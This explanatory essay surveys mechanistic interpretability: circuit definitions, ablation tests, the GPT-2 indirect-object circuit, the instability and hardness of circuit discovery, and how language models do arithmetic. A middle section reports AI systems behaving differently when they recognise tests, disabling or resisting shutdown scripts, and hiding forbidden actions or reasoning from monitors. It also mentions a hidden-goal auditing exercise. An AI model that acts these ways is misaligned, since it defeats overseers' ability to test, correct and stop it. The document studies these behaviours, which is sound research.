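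Thompson explains why circuits like this are hard to read. Human designers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at the next level up. Without these restrictions, they could not design anything complicated. Engineers who read an unfamiliar chip rely on the same restrictions. The evolutionary algorithm scored circuits only on their output, so it did not enforce these restrictions. The evolved circuit did not use its gates for logic, since their voltages could fall between those that represent 0 and 1.

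Training a neural network similarly rewards good predictions, whether or not the network has separate parts. But a network has no equivalent of a cell that acts through the power supply. The weights and architecture specify the whole computation, so a neuron with no path to the output can't affect the output. Thompson's best circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another area of the same chip, whereas a network gives nearly the same results on different hardware.

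One lesson does carry over from chips to networks: an optimizer may use anything available, including things people have decided to ignore. The networks trained with SoLU, for instance, still used their suppressed neurons. When Thompson held certain cells fixed one at a time, the damage was too small for his automatic test to detect, but holding them fixed together did noticeable damage, so he had to check them by hand. Anyone who ablates a network's components one at a time could miss small effects in the same way.

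### Impossible, or just less urgent?

Critics of full reverse engineering make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that it can't work, and the second is that researchers could do more good with something else, even if full reverse engineering might eventually work. A better method for finding parts could refute the first claim without refuting the second.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), comes closest to the first claim. They regard a large model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out too much of what the model does. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with how a model represents broad concepts across many neurons.

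The comparison with weather is not very convincing. A few averages can stand in for billions of air molecules because the molecules are largely interchangeable, but a network's weights are not. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the pieces of a model that complete "import numpy as np", the model could no longer complete that phrase, and its other predictions hardly changed.

The point about length is more serious, but a long explanation can still be useful if people can read it in sections. Nobody remembers a whole encyclopedia or keeps every gate of a modern processor in mind, but people can use both because each article or module makes sense without detailed knowledge of the others. Whether a network divides up like this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on more than size, since Thompson's circuit was very hard to explain even though it had just 32 working cells.

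Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, give reasons of both kinds. Their technical reasons are that:

- a network may spread features over several layers as well as several neurons;
- current models work through long texts, with random choices between words and calls to other software, which makes the overall computation much more complicated;
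- sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and bigger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the errors are not just interference;
- other components can compensate when researchers remove one, a problem known as self-repair, so its removal may not reveal what it did;
- training networks to be readable still looks too expensive for leading models.

Work published since then has weakened some of these points. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire study neurons directly, which avoids the errors of an autoencoder. Parameter decomposition tests the removal of components in many combinations, which should make backup components harder to miss. But most of this work still explains how a model chooses its next token. An agent that works for hours makes many thousands of such choices, and explaining each one would not necessarily explain why the agent pursued a particular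 plan.

Nanda and colleagues write that they can't rule out full reverse engineering succeeding with more time and investment, and that such work should continue as one bet among several. Nanda sounds more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who reports in his introduction that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Hendrycks, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He did foresee it, but a team's decision to change its goal is weak evidence that the old goal can't be reached.

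### What partial understanding can do

The DeepMind team's other reason is that partial understanding has already been useful. One of their main examples comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

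Nanda and colleagues found the best direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. They acknowledge that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they don't think this happened.

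In another example, DeepMind researchers investigated a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

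These cases complicate Lazebnik's idea that repair demonstrates understanding. Anthropic's researchers repaired a broken test with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, much as someone can fix a frozen computer by restarting it. Nanda and colleagues would accept that, because they want researchers to judge methods by what they achieve on practical tasks, and they count a correct prediction about an intervention as one such task.

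They reached this position partly because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 improving. They had measured success by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with few active features. In hindsight, they could not say how much accuracy was enough or what an improvement would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they expected detectors built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at uncovering things nobody had thought to look for.

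Practical tasks can mislead too, because success does not always mean that a method reveals what is going on inside a model. In one task that Nanda and colleagues recommend, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other teams tried to discover it. The teams had access to training data that included some suspicious documents, so in some cases they could find the goal with what amounted to a clever text search.

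### Would this have worked for Newton?

The reply to the argument from urgency is that basic science can't be planned around near-term results. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps.

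Both can be right, since the dispute is about how many researchers should do each kind of work. Nanda and colleagues agree that some should follow their curiosity without a practical goal, but disagree about how many. They think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it. They are less sure whether full reverse engineering is overcrowded. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it, which is few for the size of the problem but a large share of a small field.

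Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by dividing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

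Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey therefore wants better ways to monitor a model's activations directly.

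This weakens one part of the DeepMind team's argument. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but the same approach will fail on a model that does not write out the relevant reasoning. Researchers will then have to look inside the model, though not necessarily at all of it. For example, to monitor whether a model believes it is being tested, they need to find only that belief.

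A monitor can miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Engineers who search a chip for hardware Trojans have the same problem. A full account of a network would be most valuable for ruling out such surprises, and the success of partial methods on known problems doesn't show that those methods can rule them out.

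## What a set of connections must show to count as a circuit

On a chip, a gate outside the 6502's adder can affect the sum only through the few wires that lead into the adder, so an engineer has less to consider. In an ordinary neural network, almost every part can affect almost every later part. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head can influence every head in later layers through the residual stream. That makes 9,504 pairs of heads, not counting neurons. Nothing in the weights marks a group of these heads as a circuit, so a researcher has to draw a boundary and then give evidence that the parts outside it don't matter.

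### Where researchers draw the boundary

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use "circuit" for any part of a model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. They note that this is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*, where the parts are features. A forum post titled *What is a circuit?* describes a similar split. People often define a circuit as a part of a network that implements a specific computation. In practice, the post suggests, they look for components that correlate with a task and switch some off to see whether performance suffers. The other meaning is a sequence of operations on features, which is closer to what an engineer means by an adder because it includes what each step does.

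| Source | Nodes | Edges | What one circuit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features, often single neurons | Weights | Any image |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention heads at particular tokens | One head's influence on another | One task |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons and other single numbers | Nonzero weights | One task |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features at particular tokens | Influence on this prompt | One prompt |
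| Bushnaq and colleagues | Pieces of the weights | Influence on this prompt | One prompt |

A circuit for one prompt supports the narrowest conclusion, while a circuit for a task supports a broader one, limited by the example sentences the researcher chose to represent the task. The definition in *Zoom In* is the closest to that of a chip circuit, because the wheel neuron excites the car detector through the same weights whatever the picture shows.

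### Four tests

Suppose a network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher might propose A alone, B alone, or both as the circuit. Wang and colleagues use a network like this to explain their tests, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through it in detail.

A circuit is sufficient for a task if it still performs the task when the rest of the network is turned off. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces what the whole network does. A circuit is necessary if the network fails at the task without it. Suppose two sets of connections, A and B, can each perform the task alone. Then A, B and the two combined are all sufficient, but neither A nor B is necessary by itself, because the network can still use the other.

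Completeness is more demanding. The circuit and the whole network should still behave alike after someone removes the same parts from both. For any set of parts K within a circuit C of a model M, this number should be small:

incompleteness = |performance of C without K − performance of M without K|.

Suppose a network can do a task through either of two parts, A or B, and a proposed circuit contains only A. Removing A leaves nothing of the circuit, but the network still works through B. The proposed circuit is therefore incomplete, because it omits B.

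Minimality requires each part of a circuit to make a difference under some condition. If a circuit contains both A and B, and removing A makes a difference only when B is off, A still belongs in the circuit.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and an idle part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

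Researchers can test a circuit's sufficiency with one comparison, but testing its completeness requires a comparison for every possible set of its parts. A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can only try a sample.

Even a faithfulness score can mislead when the whole network's effect on a prediction is small. A common version of the score divides the circuit's effect by the network's, so a perfect score is 1. If the network's effect is 0.90 and the circuit's is 0.82, the score is 0.91. If the network's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the gap is still 0.08, but the score is 5. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely bad scores on single sentences often arise this way, and that the circuit itself may be fine.

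### Two ways to switch a part off

All four tests depend on switching parts off. Zero ablation sets a part's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to an average instead, and the result can depend on which texts go into the average. Suppose a model picks the right name to end a sentence whenever this score is above zero:

score = P + 4D − 6.

P is 5 on every text, so it carries no information. D is 1 if a name occurs twice in the text and 0 if not. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so the normal score is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3.

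| Replacement value | Score with P replaced | Score with D replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) |
| Average over the task's own sentences | 3 (right) | 3 (right) |
| Average over sentences with three different names | 3 (right) | −1 (wrong) |

Zero ablation makes P look like part of the circuit, though the rest of the model uses it only as a constant. Averaging over the task's own sentences makes D look irrelevant, because they all repeat a name and the average preserves that repetition. Only the last method distinguishes D, which carries information, from P, which doesn't. Wang and colleagues chose it for this reason, after zero ablation had given them noisy results. An engineer who planned to delete P would still want the zero-ablation result.

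### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one before it turns scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

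"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, the researchers ran the model on a sentence from the task but replaced the signal from that head to one destination with the signal the same head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, that path carried something the task needs. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

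| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
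| Name movers | Draw on "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The S-inhibition heads contribute mainly by passing on the position of the first "John" and only partly by passing on the name itself, much as a program might pass a memory address instead of the data stored there.

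The circuit's apparent size depends on what counts as a node. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the model. They also left all the layers of neurons running. Removing a single one of these layers usually didn't stop the model from doing the task, but removing every layer after the first did, so the neurons do something the circuit doesn't explain.

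The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it. When they removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Some of these backup heads had already been behaving like name movers, while others had been doing something else. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without them.

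Because of the backup heads, faithfulness alone is a poor guide. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, which was off by 0.46. But it is much easier to show that the smaller circuit is incomplete, for instance by removing a whole group of heads from both the circuit and the model and comparing the two.

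The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one group at a time, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove. This search found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Bushnaq and colleagues later built a similar search into training. In the minimality test, every head made a difference of at least 1% in some condition.

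Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, which should do no harm, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result still supports their explanation on sentences unlike those they used to find the circuit.

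### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes a test may have rivals that pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, the function that gives the sum digit of two binary digits. There are several ways to build XOR from gates:

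- (first OR second) AND NOT (first AND second)
- (first AND NOT second) OR (second AND NOT first)

An engineer can see which version of a circuit a chip uses. In a small neural network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

Graded activations help explain how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", but an AND gate if only 2 does. Chip designers avoid this problem by fixing which voltages count as 1.

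The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement. A circuit only had to be sufficient, so some of the 85 may be a smaller circuit plus neurons that do nothing, and others may be halves of a redundant pair that a completeness test would reject. But Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter method, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They copied those neurons' activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

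Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered that number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Large language models have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks, so these experiments on small networks don't show how many rival circuits to expect in them. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

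### New examples, new circuits

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search twice and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with a fast, widely used method that estimates each connection's importance on every example, averages the estimates and keeps the connections with the highest averages. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one.

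| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The same examples, resampled at random | 0.561 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. In these averages, paraphrasing changed circuits least, although some later papers cite this study for the claim that it changes them markedly. The averages aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap further. In one case, the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.086.

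Many of these circuits were also poor, so it is not surprising that they varied. On the indirect-object task, most of the circuits from one Llama model had fewer than ten connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of sentences. But the search method does not account for all the variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured importance exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size.

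Wu and colleagues found a sharper effect of wording when they studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The book on the table". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Random error in the search would not produce such a clear split by template. The earlier paraphrasing test left out this task, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

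A processor uses the same adder whichever program needs a sum. If a language model uses different connections for differently worded versions of one task, a circuit found with a fixed set of templates may not apply to a new wording. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit for a whole task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Training models to have sparse weights did not adequately solve the problem in their tests.

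### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using statistics that were standard at the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems, since many of its methods can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

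The paper's own experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers still give different words different activations, and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The probes had found information available in the text, so their accuracy is not evidence that BERT had computed anything about sentiment.

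*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains no new experiments on circuits. It cites earlier work, including exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues that found many incompatible explanations even in small random networks. Those results are weaker evidence about circuits in large trained models. Drori's circuit for a task that a trained model had never learned also casts doubt on circuit explanations.

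The remedy the paper proposes is to run the same search on random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The check is useful but, as the paper acknowledges, weak. Even if a circuit outperforms random networks, other circuits in the trained network may perform as well.

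### Making circuits stable

One response to unstable circuits is to improve the method used to find them. Wu and colleagues gradually change one input into another and weight each step by how much a connection's activation changes during it. The standard method weights every step equally. When Wu and colleagues resample the examples, their circuits vary no more than the standard method's, and often less.

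In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee that works with any search method. They delete a random selection of the examples, run the search on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in nearly all the results, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise leave it undecided.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose each run deletes each example with a probability of 90%, and a component appears in 95% of runs. If someone changes five examples, a run has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of deleting all five, in which case the change can't affect it. The change can therefore alter the results of at most 41% of runs, so the component still appears in at least 54%, a majority. If each run deleted only half the examples, the same argument would not cover even one change. The guarantee therefore depends on a search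 that works with small samples.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, they also worked better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The circuit for "African crocodile", for instance, kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds. But a new set of templates would change far more than five examples, and a stable circuit isn't necessarily correct. In the network with two copies of its input, a search that always returned A would be perfectly stable but would always miss B.

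### Checking against a known answer

Two circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without first identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. If two networks use the same algorithm, the variants of one should look about as similar to the other network as to their original.

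To test the method on networks with known algorithms, researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers built each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. The method gave high scores to pairs of networks with the same program. Pairs with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting program paired with a counting one scored 0.01.

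Testing a method on a model built to contain a known circuit is the closest equivalent in interpretability to checking a netlist against its original design. The test can expose a method that fails on easy cases, but passing it doesn't guarantee success on ordinary models, because training may produce algorithms messier than anything a person would write.

On the indirect-object task, the method scored pairs of models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, much higher than mixed pairs, which averaged 0.13. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts to alter, so the result isn't independent of them. If a circuit left out something important, some of the variants would no longer use the original algorithm.

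### Deciding between rivals

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. Removing a part can establish its relevance, but several accounts of what it does may predict the same change. To establish its role, researchers need an intervention for which the rival accounts predict different results. Such an intervention fully distinguishes the rival accounts of the network with two copies of its input.

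| Intervention | Circuit A predicts | Circuit B predicts | Circuit with both predicts | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A, input 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force A to 1, input 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Observing ordinary behaviour can't distinguish the three circuits, but removing A rules out the first and forcing A on rules out the second. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice, where a brain area on each side holds a pattern of activity while the animal prepares to move. The pattern recovered when researchers briefly silenced one side, but not when they silenced both. They needed both experiments to show that each side can maintain the pattern and restore it in the other.

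The same approach favours the larger indirect-object circuit over the smaller one. The smaller circuit implies that the model should fail without its name movers, but removing them hardly changed the model's behaviour. New inputs can also test an explanation. Repeating both names should cause trouble if the model discards the repeated name, but not if it always picks the first name.

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish two circuits, and backup parts may become active only on certain texts. Some rival explanations may pass every available test, as the two XOR algorithms did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them in that case instead of picking one. How much the choice matters depends on what the explanation is for. Circuits A and B predict ordinary behaviour equally well, but if an engineer deleted circuit A to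 stop the behaviour, it would continue.

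## Whether explanations of single behaviours add up to a whole network

An engineer who understands one stage of the 6502's adder can work out how it combines with the next without starting the analysis again, because only the carry passes between them.

Researchers who have explained how a language model picks a pronoun or closes a bracket would like to combine those explanations into an account of the whole network. Whether they can depends on how much information passes between the network's parts, and on whether one part's effect changes with what the others are doing.

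### Counting connections and combinations

Two adjacent layers with 10,000 components each have 100 million possible connections between them. Checking one per second would take more than three years. Training with sparse weights removes most of these connections, but so far only in small models.

Combinations grow much faster than connections. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, because each component is either in or out.

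| Components | Possible subsets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | About 1 million |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | A number with 3,011 digits |

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. Twenty names have more than two quintillion possible orders, yet anyone can alphabetize them in a minute without checking most of those orders. Finding circuits could also be easy if a similar shortcut exists.

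### Which questions are provably hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied two questions about networks of ReLU neurons:

- Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input?
- Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

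In both cases the circuit has to work with every other neuron removed. Both questions are provably NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few theorists expect, no method can answer them for every network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

One of their proofs turns an older hard problem into a network. Given a list of who knows whom, the problem is to decide whether it contains k people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each acquaintance and two more. They set the weights so that such a group exists exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of

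k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons. For a group of four, that is 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. A fast way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also be a fast way to find such groups, and nobody knows one.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem much easier. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close as the user likes in percentage terms. Under standard assumptions, neither can fast methods that only have to be right with high probability or in nearly all cases. These proofs don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the size of the smallest one.

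*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by the same researchers, covers more questions, and the table lists the main ones. "Hard" means at least as hard as the problems above, or as those problems with the yes and no answers swapped.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that is sufficient by itself? | Hard | Hard, probably more so |
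| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that produces another input's output when their activations are copied from it? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | Hard | Hard |
| Can the network do without any k neurons from a given set? | Hard | Hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |

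The last task is easy for given inputs because the circuit doesn't have to be small. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the last neuron removed. Some popular search programs work roughly like this. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why those programs often find something useful, but also why their circuits can contain idle parts or fail on new inputs.

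These NP-hardness proofs don't show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find, because such a proof needs only some hard cases, and the networks in these proofs were built to encode puzzles. Chips have the same problem in principle, since deciding whether any input can make an arbitrary circuit of gates output 1 is also NP-hard. Engineers can still read chips because designers build them from familiar modules.

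Training might also produce structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, since the methods may be poor or a network may have several good circuits. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, preferred a larger one for the indirect-object task because it was more complete.

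### Parts whose effects don't add up

Even with a good circuit for every behaviour, researchers might not be able to combine them. The simplest case would be one in which, for any two parts A and B,

effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B.

Parts of a neural network can interact in ways that make their combined effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers therefore can't rely on studying each part once and adding up the results.

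Many weak contributions can matter together. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Llama3-8B completes problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that each slightly raise the scores of many possible answers. The table uses three invented rules, with invented scores, to show how such neurons could together produce the right answer.

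| Rule | Score for 157 | Score for 158 | Score for 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

The rules' combined scores pick out 158, though no single rule does. Without the second rule, 157 ties with 158, and without the third, 168 does too. Accuracy doesn't add up across rules the way scores do, because the model's answer depends only on which total is highest.

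In Llama3-8B, switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It is less clear how much weak contributions matter outside arithmetic, since the number of neurons needed per token varies widely between models.

Different tasks can also share components. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons most important for each of the four basic arithmetic operations were important for that operation only. The rest were important for at least one other operation, so an edit meant to change subtraction could also change addition.

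Reuse isn't a problem if a component does the same job every time, as a processor's adder does. Some evidence suggests that language models reuse components this way. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models turn a word problem into an abstract form before calculating, and later work found that this form stays the same when the wording changes. But GPT-2 small uses quite different connections to choose a verb when the sentence structure changes. Researchers therefore need to check whether a component they have already explained does the same job in a new task.

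Removing one part of a network can change what the others do. For example, removing the name mover heads from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

That measurement dates from 2022, but the DeepMind team still gave compensation as one of its reasons for changing goals in 2025. To find backups, researchers have to remove parts in combination, and 10,000 components make about 50 million pairs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking for backups is hard in general, but manageable if researchers can narrow the search to a few candidates. Parameter decomposition uses an adversary to search for harmful combinations during training, but the adversary can still find some afterwards.

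### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a network's behaviour has a compact explanation, because people know the right answers and the 6502 chip shows that one short procedure can produce them all.

Some small networks learn a single, simple procedure. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

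The network doesn't add the angles directly. It multiplies their sines and cosines, using formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

It then scores each possible answer c by how close a + b − c comes to a whole number of turns:

score of c = cos(a + b − c).

On a clock with 100 positions, the right answer scores 1 and the next position scores 0.998, which is too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles at once and adds the scores. On a circle where each step is seven times as large, the next position scores only 0.905.

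Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that general-purpose language models add numbers in a similar way. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they found that numbers lie along a helix, which circles like a clock hand but also rises as the numbers get larger. Layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix with 9 parameters described the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They also found helices for the sum in two other models.

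Nikankin and colleagues concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They also studied GPT-J, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Most of their evidence comes from Llama3-8B, where they could reproduce most of the model's arithmetic with only 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total. They then compared the problems that activated each neuron with those that fitted a simple rule, such as "the first number is even". About 91% of the 3,200 neurons examined for each operation matched at least one rule, though an overlap of just over 60% was enough to count as a match.

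The best evidence that models use separate rules comes from removing neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy usually fell more on problems that fitted the rule than on others. If a model used one procedure for every sum, breaking a step should affect all sums. They also found that removing neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of important neurons whose rules didn't apply.

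Their rules explain the model's mistakes less well. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules covered.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading one of ten positions on a circle, and a neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could be reading the height of a helix. In that case, the helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe how individual neurons use that representation. Nikankin and colleagues similarly treat earlier work on circular features as part of the explanation. A helix for the sum doesn't show that the model computed the sum with a single procedure, since many partial rules could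 produce the same result.

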